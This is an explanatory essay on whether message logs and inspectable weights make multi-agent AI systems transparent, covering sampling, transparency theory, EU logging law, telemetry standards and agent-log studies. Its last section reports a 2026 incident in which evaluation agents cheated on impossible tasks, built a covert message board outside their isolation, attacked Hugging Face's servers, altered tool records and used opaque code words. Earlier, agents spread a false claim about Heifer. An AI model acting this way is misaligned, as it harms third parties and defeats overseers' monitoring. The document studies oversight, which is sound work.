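# How far message logs and inspectable weights make multi-agent AI transparent

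## The claim that AI agents can be fully inspected

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that work together by exchanging messages and reading and changing shared files. Companies use such systems to write software, and social scientists use them to simulate groups of people. Operators can keep a copy of every message, and whoever holds the models can copy and examine the numbers that make them up. Nobody can do that with a human committee. Some people conclude that such a system has no hidden parts, and that a full account of each program is therefore a full account of the whole.

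That conclusion runs together several things a person might mean by "inspect". They come apart once one looks at how the programs work.

### From a model to a group of agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The computation passes through many layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers, the activations, by a grid of other numbers, the weights, which training has fixed. *Neuron Interpretation*, a course page from the Bau Lab, works through a toy layer with nine weights. The input activations are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the first row of weights is 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the first output is 0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6, or about 0.67. The third row gives a negative number, which the layer replaces with zero. A real model has billions of weights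 and adds a mechanism that lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions.

The final layer produces a score z for every possible token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 the highest-scoring token rises to 87% and the lowest falls below 2%. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. At a given temperature, the weights and the text determine the probabilities but not which token is picked, so a model that wrote "approve" might have written "reject" from the same weights and input.

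On its own, a model only continues text. To make an agent, a programmer wraps the model in a loop that sends it instructions and a list of tools. When the model writes something that the loop recognises as a request, such as a web search, the loop carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, describe a similar design, in which a program calls a model repeatedly to pursue goals stored in a form people can read. Interpreting a stored goal still takes some knowledge of the loop, because the loop could paste the same sentence under the heading "never do this". Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Transparency in Agentic AI*, that the system must keep some state from step to step. An agent's transcript is the record of one run, including its inputs, outputs,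 tool calls and results, and its written reasoning if the operator keeps that.

A firm might hand its travel bookings to three agents: a planner that decides on trips, a searcher that looks for flights, and a payer that buys the tickets. The planner sends the searcher a request for the cheapest refundable fare to Lisbon on Tuesday. The searcher sends the payer a flight, and the payer buys a ticket that turns out to be non-refundable. The message log, the record of what the agents sent to one another, contains two short messages.

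It is debatable whether the travel firm's small pipeline is a multi-agent system. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, La Malfa et al. (2025) argue that many systems described as multi-agent lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment, all of which older research on multi-agent systems took seriously. At the other extreme are populations of agents that keep long-term memories, write tools for one another and act without a prompt. The claim of full inspectability covers both kinds of system, but it is much easier to believe of the travel firm's pipeline.

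### The argument and its best case

Set out in steps, the claim looks like this:

1. The operators log every message that the agents exchange.
2. Whoever holds the models can examine every weight.
3. So every fact about each agent is available.
4. So an account of the agents leaves nothing for a group-level explanation to add.

A group-level explanation cites a property of the group, such as its goal, norm or structure, without listing what each member did. An example is "The firm's booking process had no check on fare conditions." The fourth step relies on something like methodological individualism, the view that we should explain social facts through individuals, their states and their interactions.

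There is a real case for the first three steps, and it starts from how hard it is to study people. A historian studying a cabinet meeting has the minutes and some self-serving memoirs. She cannot copy the prime minister, pause him mid-sentence or rerun the meeting with one remark left out.

Artificial neural networks are easier to inspect than brains. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies the insides of such networks, describes several advantages. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, and they can collect more data later because the neurons don't change. They have all the connections and their strengths, while neuroscientists struggle even to map which neurons connect to which. They can also switch a neuron off or force it on. Researchers at different institutions can study the same network, so one can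 refer to a car detector by its number and the others can look it up. According to the essay, having all the weights means that "in principle we have everything we need" to reason through the network, although doing so is tricky. Its main example is an image classifier whose early stages have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough to study one by one. The models inside today's agents are enormously larger.

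For groups, *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) similarly argues that social science experimenters can scale, repeat and manipulate a society of language-model agents in ways they cannot with all-human teams.

The most developed version of this claim comes from artificial life, a field that tries to grow lifelike behaviour from simple units to learn which conditions produce it. Researchers in the field have long faced a trade-off between how much a system can express and how easily it can be understood. A cell in a cellular automaton follows a small lookup table that anyone can read, but such a simple unit can express very little. Systems rich enough to be interesting are mostly too opaque to question. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) argue that collectives of language-model agents escape this trade-off and are "complex yet interpretable". Because the agents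 talk in natural language, a researcher can watch a norm form or a convention spread in the text itself. In older simulations, she would have had to infer it from changes in abstract variables.

Najarro and colleagues count six channels through which a researcher can study the units. Four come from existing work on single models: the model's outward behaviour, the parts of an input that caused an output, the concepts in its activations, and the circuits that perform particular computations. They add the agent's own account of itself, in its running text or in answer to questions, and the traces that agents leave in a shared environment, such as files and tool calls. One of their examples is TerraLingua, a simulated society whose members have limited resources and finite lifespans. An observer agent, the "AI Anthropologist", reconstructs the society's history from logs and from the artefacts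 that dead agents left.

All this is good support for the first step of the argument, and even for the idea that the messages are worth reading, but it gives much less support to the rest. The same paper describes the individual agents as "internally rather complex and opaque". Its guiding analogy compares an agent to a cell, whose huge complexity a biologist studying the whole organism mostly sets aside. Najarro and colleagues claim legibility for the layer between the agents, despite what goes on inside each one. They also warn that an agent's reports about itself can be deceptive or incomplete, so researchers should check them against other channels.

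The paper also requires a good experimental system to let researchers trace large-scale phenomena back to small-scale conditions, which sounds difficult if the small scale is opaque. But the conditions Najarro and colleagues have in mind seem to be mostly ones an experimenter can set: the prompts, the memory files, and who may talk to whom. An experimenter can edit a memory file and see what changes in the group without knowing how the model turns the file into a decision. This is a respectable way to do science, but it doesn't support the third step, that every fact about each agent is available. Najarro and colleagues never take the fourth step. If anything, they lean against it, since they expect important behaviour to arise from interaction and want researchers to study it at that level.

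### What it would take for an agent to be transparent

Philosophers of science faced this problem before language models existed, because computer simulations produced results that nobody could check by hand. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the definition that most later discussion starts from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

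On this definition, a system is opaque or transparent only to a particular person at a particular time. The searcher in the travel firm may be opaque to the accountant but much less so to the engineer who wrote its loop, and it may be less opaque to both a month later, after an investigation. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that debates about AI often leave unclear whether "opacity" refers to a property of the system or to the situation of the people looking at it. Humphreys's wording ties it to the people, though in the essential case the system must also be one they cannot fully understand.

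Whether an agent can be fully inspected depends on what counts as "relevant". A model with 100 billion weights performs very roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. Someone who checked one every second, without sleep, would need a little over 6,000 years. If each of those operations counts as relevant, then every such agent is essentially opaque to every human being, and the claim of full inspection is false. But that refutation is too easy, because nobody who wants to know about the Lisbon ticket wants the multiplications. Humphreys allows that what counts as relevant varies with the kind of process, and that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds trivial. For agents, it varies above all with the question someone is asking.

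In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that people lump together. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

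For the searcher, knowing a particular run means knowing the fare page that the airline's site returned that afternoon, the exact version of the model, the temperature and the random draws. Such detail can matter. In one of Creel's examples, cosmic rays flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, which reading the source code would not reveal. A good transcript of an agent's run records much of this detail, but seldom the random draws or the state of the hardware.

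Structure is harder to understand in the model than in the loop that runs it. If the searcher's loop cuts off every web page after a fixed number of characters, and the fare conditions were below the cutoff, an engineer who understands the loop will find the problem. The loop is ordinary code and may be quite short. The model inside it has weights instead of program instructions. According to Creel, an observer with the input and the weights could trace every neuron's response in a small network through to the final answer, but still not know why the network got the answer right or how much each neuron contributed.

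So functional transparency is missing. Creel points out that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms: the learning procedure, which its engineers know because they wrote it, and the algorithm it learned, which nobody wrote. For the searcher, the second would be the rule for choosing a particular flight given the word "refundable" and a page of fares. Neither the log nor the list of weights contains a statement of that rule. Researchers have tried to recover such rules from weights and activations, with partial success.

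Creel argues, against earlier writers, that the three kinds of knowledge are separable. Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. Creel replies that a person could examine every step and still not see how the steps together produce the result. Tracing one run also shows an investigator only what the searcher did with this page, not what it would do with the next. Having the weights and knowing what happened in a run do not together amount to knowing the rule, so the argument for full inspection fails.

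### Available, read and understood

*Seeing without knowing*, an article on holding algorithms to account, cautions against assuming that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works. With agents, it helps to distinguish between records that are available, read and understood. A record is available if someone with access could retrieve it, and it has been read once someone has gone through it. That person has understood it when they can answer the question that led them to look. For the ticket, the question might be what change to the fare page or the instructions would have led the searcher to a different flight. Someone can retrieve, read and understand a short email within ten seconds, which is probably why people so easily confuse the three.

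Much of the available information goes unread. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) explains that for an agent that delegates work to stay fully informed, every sub-agent would have to expose every intermediate step, and the delegating agent would have to process all of it, including the material it had delegated to avoid handling. Human overseers are no better placed. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, each agent's log may be perfectly legible while the planning behind a decision is spread across many agents and handoffs, so no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning. The framework mentions software that searches, clusters and summarises such records. This helps, but a person who reads a summary has not read the record, and if a language model wrote the summary, that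 model's workings are also in question.

Even experts can miss errors in public code that they are free to read. Creel describes how cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard software packages. The comparison exposed coding errors that had gone unnoticed in the field, although scientists had relied on both packages.

A complete record of a system can still leave it poorly understood, as *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrates with an example that involves no AI. Jonas and Kording treated the chip from an early Atari games console as if it were a brain. They had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and a simulator that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The chip was deterministic, and they could manipulate it freely.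 They ran three games on it and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

In one test, the researchers disabled the transistors one at a time to see whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few stopped only one game, because they carry out small general operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs at that moment and another does not. A researcher who saw only the test results could mistake one of these for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. The analyses found real structure in the data, but nothing like the account of registers, instructions and arithmetic that an engineering student learns.

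Jonas and Kording show that investigators can have full data, full control and perfect repeatability and still lack an explanation. This does not prove that complete records are useless, or that nobody can understand a network from its weights. Engineers understand the chip completely, and its wiring diagram made the simulator possible. The study also used the methods of neuroscience, not the ones that AI researchers have since built for their own models.

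Humphreys quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that raises the difficulty at a higher level of description. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would leave its owner with "a mountain of computer tape", and the owner would still have to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Those terms describe the water, and a list of molecules does not include them. The owner needs the concept of temperature before she can find temperature in the tape, although a defender of the fourth step may be right that temperature is nothing over and above the molecules.

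*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that a message between agents may be clear in human language while the internal state it produces in the receiving model is richer than the words. Someone reading the log could then understand the message without knowing how the receiving model interpreted it. Only experiments can show how often this difference matters.

How fully agents can be inspected depends on the case, because the record, the reader and the question differ. Raza and colleagues find that the research literature has not settled what operators should record over an agent's lifetime or how to verify the records. The questions for each case are therefore what the operators recorded, what people wanted to know, what they could not learn from the record, and what would have let them learn it.

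Suppose the firm kept the message log and all three transcripts for the Lisbon ticket. If the accountant wants to know what the ticket cost and which agent picked it, she can look it up. If she wants to know why the searcher picked it, the transcript shows that the fare page was cut off above the conditions, which suggests a reason. But she can't tell from the transcript whether the searcher would have chosen differently if it had seen the conditions. Someone would have to run the searcher again on the full page, more than once because its output is sampled. To learn why nobody caught the mistake, she has to compare the three agents' instructions and notice that a check is missing from all of them. The two sides of the dispute over group-level explanation disagree about whether that missing check is a fact about the three agents or about the booking process.

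## What logs contain and what a full record would require

The accountant in the Lisbon case could look up the price only because the firm had kept the transcripts. Agents can run without anyone saving a record, so what survives depends mostly on legal duties and the default settings of the builders' logging software.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires a "high-risk" AI system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. For most of these systems, the article states what the logs are for but not which events they must record. The logs must help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and must let both the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor it in use.

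Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces from a camera against a database, have a list of minimum log contents. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. There is no such list for agents. The purposes arguably imply one, since risks would be hard to notice in a log without tool results, but each company has to work out the contents for itself. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from aai-institute, interprets the article as requiring a log of each use of the model, plus version numbers for the data and an identifier that links a model to the process that produced it.

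Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, but only those "under their control", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A firm that rents a model over the internet does not control what the model's owner records. Article 19 covers providers, and the law firm Taylor Wessing gives their minimum as six months too.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities are treated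 separately. The duties would probably never apply to the travel firm's agents, because booking flights is not one of the high-risk uses.

### What logging software records by default

Software standards probably shape logs more than the law does. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what programs do in a common format. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a pointer to the operation that triggered it. For the searcher, one span would cover the whole run, and smaller spans inside it would cover each model call and tool use.

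OpenTelemetry has special conventions for generative AI. As they stood in late 2025, when the project still labelled them as under development, they sorted the fields for a model call roughly like this:

| Status | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | The type of operation; the model's provider |
| Required in some cases | The model requested, if known; the random seed, if the request sets one; the type of error, if the call fails |
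| Recommended | Temperature and other sampling settings; the model name that the provider returns; the numbers of tokens read and written |
| Only if the operator opts in | The system's instructions; the messages sent to the model; the model's output; the definitions of its tools |

The last row matters most here. Under the conventions, software should not capture message content by default, with good reason, since it can be very large and can contain personal data. But if the travel firm installed such software and never changed the settings, its log might show only that the searcher called a model at 14:02, that the call took three seconds, and that the model read 5,200 tokens and wrote 90. The log would not include any of the message text, such as the word "Lisbon". Operators can record every message, but someone has to decide to do so before the run.

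*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes a fuller log as typical, with inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that even this falls short of what Article 12 requires where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The Lisbon ticket fits that description quite well. More logging may not help, though, since a missing check leaves no entry.

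### The fields of a full record

Suppose the firm wanted to be able to reconstruct the searcher's run afterwards, and perhaps to run it again. It would need to keep:

- **The exact version of the model.** A product name is not enough, because the provider can change the model behind the name. If the firm holds the weights, it can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file does.
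- **The full context at each step**, meaning all the text that went into the model, including any instructions that the loop or the provider added.
- **Tool results.** The airline's fare page may be different tomorrow.
- **The order and time of events** across all the agents. If two agents edit one file, the firm needs to know which edit came first.
- **Sampling settings**, such as the temperature.
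- **The random seed**, the number that starts the random-number generator. The same generator with the same seed gives the same draws.
- **Serving conditions**: the hardware, the software version, the number format, and the other requests that the server was handling at the same moment, since these can slightly change how the machine rounds its numbers.

OpenTelemetry captures the timing well and often the settings, as well as the context and tool results if the operator turns this on. Its conventions had no standard field for the other requests on the provider's server, and a firm that rents its model couldn't have filled one in.

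Some questions can be answered without the whole list. An accountant who wants to know what the searcher read and wrote can find out from the context and the tool results. The seed and the serving conditions matter for reproducing the run exactly.

At the other extreme, Raza and colleagues propose a compact standard record, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which contains a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, hashes of the evidence it used, and information about policy and fairness. The hashes would let an auditor confirm that nobody had altered the stored fare page since the purchase. They leave testing the packet in real systems to future work, and it serves a narrower purpose than reconstruction. A summary of the plan does not include the text the model received when it chose the flight.

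### What an agent had in view

A complete message log does not necessarily include the full context an agent saw. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, warn that this context can be hard to reconstruct exactly, even in a controlled test. Part of the input comes from the test, part from the loop and tools around the model, and sometimes more from the model's provider.

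A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run outgrows the window, the software has to drop the older text or replace it with a summary. The log may still contain every message, but the agent acts on the shortened version.

The AI Village, a long-running project in which agents pursue shared goals, shows how far a message log can differ from a full record. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Its 27 agents run for eight hours a day, each with its own virtual computer, and communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents. At the start of a session, the software gives an agent its identity, its tools and current goal, recent chat messages, its memory file and a limited history of what it did on its computer. The agent then acts one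 step at a time. After 40 actions, it must decide what to add to the memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary.

If the summaries omit work an agent has already done, the agent repeats it, which is merely inconvenient. Omitting doubts about a result is more troublesome. For example, an entry might read "That issue has been resolved" when the original check was only partial. Within a session, an agent can often notice the mismatch and go back to its action log. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion remains, and other agents may build on it.

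The Village's agents built an online tool for checking who qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International replied with a polite, probably automated refusal. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and saved that to memory as something to mention in future messages. By the end, they were telling prospects that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check over 100 million people. The original email is enough to show that the claim was false, but explaining why an agent made it in week two would require the memory file as it stood that day, because the agent may not have been able to see the refusal.

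According to Kozobarich, the Village's agents can now search their own history, but the records they produce mostly go unused. An investigator therefore cannot assume that a particular agent took a document into account just because the document exists. She needs a record of what the software put into the agent's context and what the agent opened.

Storing that record as a full copy of every context wastes space. If each step of a 100-step run adds 1,000 tokens and the loop sends the model everything so far, the finished transcript has 100,000 tokens, but the contexts add up to 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million. Storing each piece of text once and noting which pieces went into each call takes less space. If the loop only adds text, the order of events is enough to rebuild every context. If it cuts or summarises text, the operator also has to log each cut and summary, which is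 easy to forget because these changes aren't messages between agents.

### The numbers inside the model

So far the record has contained only text and settings. Someone who takes "fully inspectable" literally might also want the model's activations.

A published model shows how big that record would be. DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model from December 2024, meaning that anyone can download its weights. It is old by now, but its configuration makes the sums easy. It has 61 layers, and it passes a list of 7,168 numbers from one layer to the next. At two bytes per number, storing one such list per layer takes

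61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes per token,

or nearly 0.9 megabytes. For a transcript of a million tokens, that comes to about 870 gigabytes. English text takes very roughly four bytes per token, so the transcript itself would fill about 4 megabytes. The activations are some 200,000 times as large, and this counts only one list per layer. The model computes many more numbers inside each layer.

The computation is also large. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them per token, because each layer sends the token to a few of its many specialised parts. At two operations per active weight, the model performs about 74 billion operations per token, or 7.4 × 10¹⁶ for the million tokens.

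Full inspection does not require storing the activations if they can be recomputed. An investigator can feed the recorded text back through the same model and read the activations at every layer. She doesn't need the random seed, because the transcript already shows which tokens the software picked. A server that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform the operations estimated above in 74 seconds. The actual time would be longer, because the estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones and counts each token only once, but the computation would still be practical for one transcript.

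However, the reply holds only if the investigator has the same weights, which rules out most customers of a company that keeps its weights private. Even the company may have retired the model or deleted the text. The investigator also needs the exact sequence of tokens for each call, including hidden instructions and any reasoning the provider withholds from customers. She must match the serving conditions closely too, because different rounding can produce slightly different numbers.

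An investigator can use the 4 megabytes of text to recover the 870 gigabytes of activations, so size is probably not the main obstacle. If the loop summarised the context and nobody kept the version that went into the model, the investigator can still compute activations, but only for an input that the agent never received.

### What logs do achieve

Logs are still useful evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues show how much people miss when they don't read them. Tests of AI agents usually report only whether the agent passed, and reviewers who read the logs have found many misleading passes and failures. Some agents found the answer to a programming task in the project's stored history. In other cases, missing tools or faulty scoring made a capable agent look incapable.

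Kirgis and colleagues' main example is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated traveller. The agent must look things up in a database and follow the airline's written policy. They used other language models to search the logs of 13 models for tasks that the test had marked wrongly, then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

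The researchers used a score called pass^5, the estimated share of tasks that an agent would get right five times out of five. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the faulty tasks. However, they had begun by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. The two averages imply a score of under 2% on the removed tasks. The specific errors the researchers found by reading are therefore better evidence that the test was at fault than the rise in the average. An earlier team had independently found many of the same errors, which strengthens that evidence.

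The logs also revealed differences that were not visible in the scores. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. With only 13 tasks, the exact ratio may not hold up elsewhere, but an airline would still want to know about the difference.

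Kirgis and colleagues accept that language models read logs imperfectly, and they ask researchers to check the models' labels against human judgements on fresh examples. They argue that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is still much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They do not claim that log analysis is sufficient, and they advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. If agents that reread the policy succeed more often, researchers cannot tell from the logs alone whether rereading caused the success, because those agents may have had easier customers.

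### What builders want to see

People who build these systems want several different things from a record. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology organisation who had built multi-agent tools and used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, and five had roles such as product manager or designer. A small sample from one employer cannot show how common each view is, but it does show the range of things people can mean by "transparency".

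One participant wanted open models, open code and a package that lets others reproduce the results. Another imagined a group chat that users could scroll through, or a flow diagram if the agents worked more like a business process. Others cared more about telling users what the system cannot do. Several wanted audit logs to work out why something had happened, including what information an agent fetched and why it picked a particular tool.

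One builder asked, "what does this agent know that is able to make that decision?" The builder wanted the answer at every moment, because corruption could enter through an agent's context. A scrolling group chat shows what the agents sent to one another, but not what each agent had in view when it acted.

The "catch-22" of the title came from a participant who said that transparency matters for long-term trust but is seldom the main concern early on, when customers first want proof that the system works. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency after something has gone wrong. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend some basic measures from the start, and ways to investigate failures later. Starting early matters because much of a full record cannot be recovered afterwards. The travel firm can turn on message recording the day after its first bad ticket, but by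 then the airline may have changed the fare page that the searcher read.

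## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and its thousand transcripts

OpenAI kept a far fuller record than the travel firm did. When a group of its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI had the messages the agents had sent one another and a transcript of nearly every agent involved. The transcripts included the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI let outside researchers study this material. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could and couldn't learn from it, and which of their own results they don't fully trust.

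### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. Each task names a vulnerability that the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

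Many of the tasks were impossible because the named vulnerability could not yield the flag. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They could all install software from Artifactory, a shared store of packages, and late on 8 July one of them found that it could leave text there for others to see and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on this improvised message board. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the unsolved 22%.

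By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. During the attack, agents ran commands on the company's production servers and copied private data.

### A century of reading

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

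The two main sources were a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments, because agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Put back together, the entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to "many millions of tokens", but OpenAI withheld the exact lengths.

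Any estimate of the reading time therefore rests on assumptions. Suppose that the average transcript has 3 million tokens, that a token is about three quarters of a word, and that a person reads 240 words a minute. The time needed is

1,300 × 3,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 240 ≈ 12.2 million minutes,

or about 203,000 hours. Someone who read for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need just over a century. With an average of 1 million tokens the answer is 34 years, and with 10 million it is nearly 340. Much of the text is probably code and program output, which most people read more slowly than prose, so these figures may be too low. They also allow no time for thinking about any of it.

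Reading the messages would be much faster. At ten seconds each, one person could get through all 63,000 in about 22 working days, without opening the files. But the messages are hard to follow on their own. The first one on the main board asked for help with a named task and added only "NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA". According to the sender's transcript, this meant that the program threw away the output of the faulty code, so no other part of the program "consumed" it and the bug could not lead to the flag. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks.

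Najarro and colleagues expected agents that talk in natural language to be easy to follow as a group. On this board, the language was only partly natural. Wijk told reporters that code words such as "ResetNexus" and "poisoned" often confused the AI systems that helped with the analysis, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He said the researchers felt conversational in the lingo by the end.

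### Gaps in the record

The investigators eventually had 1,300 transcripts, but during their first visit OpenAI gave them about 80, then some 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit they tested how much this set of about 285 covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out file fragments, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the search found the writers of only three of these. OpenAI ran a larger version of the test with around 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

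The investigators revised their account when they saw the rest of the activity. They had at first taken the word PHASEONE, which kept turning up on the board, for a phase of some large project, but it was the name of an agent, one of the main coordinators. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day in the offices. Until then, the investigators had found nothing in the smaller set to show that their reading of the word was wrong.

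For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time an AI agent found the exact action that had written 93 of them. For six others it identified the likely writer but not the action, and for the remaining message it found no writer. Wijk and colleagues infer that their transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%.

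The remaining gaps were systematic. Some transcripts broke off early, so the investigators lacked the ends of some runs, where agents submit their answers. They therefore could not say with confidence which cheating methods agents had ultimately used.

Resets erased other stretches of the transcripts. Each agent worked in a container, a walled-off virtual computer, which reset from time to time. A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and erased the same stretch from the transcript. Messages already on the board stayed there, so the message log could preserve something that the transcript had lost. One agent wrote in its chain of thought about seeing messages that it had sent but did not remember. The investigators estimate that resets removed from the transcripts 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

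The board was not quite complete either, because agents also left messages elsewhere in Artifactory and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through Artifactory. The copy of the board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited much by then, but they can't rule it out.

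The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI considered it infeasible to recover them in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 50 and 14:10 at step 60, they placed step 53 at 14:03, even if that step had taken most of the ten minutes.

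To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a weak check on estimates in long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the ones that had been estimated were accurate to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to date the main events, but less reliable for telling which of two agents had an idea first.

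About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had altered. Every alteration the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but subtle ones would be harder to spot. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two claims could both be true if they concern different logs, but Wijk and colleagues describe their transcripts as the real ones. They did not see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August. Either way, investigators usually treat a log as evidence independent of the party it describes, and here they couldn't fully do so.

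The public can see less of the evidence than the investigators could. The investigators could read the transcripts only in OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI let them quote 30 extracts from the chains of thought verbatim, so many of the others are paraphrased. The investigators believe the redactions left out nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

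### AI agents as readers

Three people had six days to analyze a century's worth of reading, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. By the third visit, OpenAI allowed them to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to go through 3.9 billion tokens once in about ten minutes.

The investigators had the model search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving humans. For each stretch of text, it listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated examples along with some random ones and wrote up the findings. This produced well over 1,000 pages. The investigators had no time to read and use much of the final analysis for three of the 12 searches, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. The unstudied parts,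 which a model wrote in August, may answer some questions about how the agents worked together.

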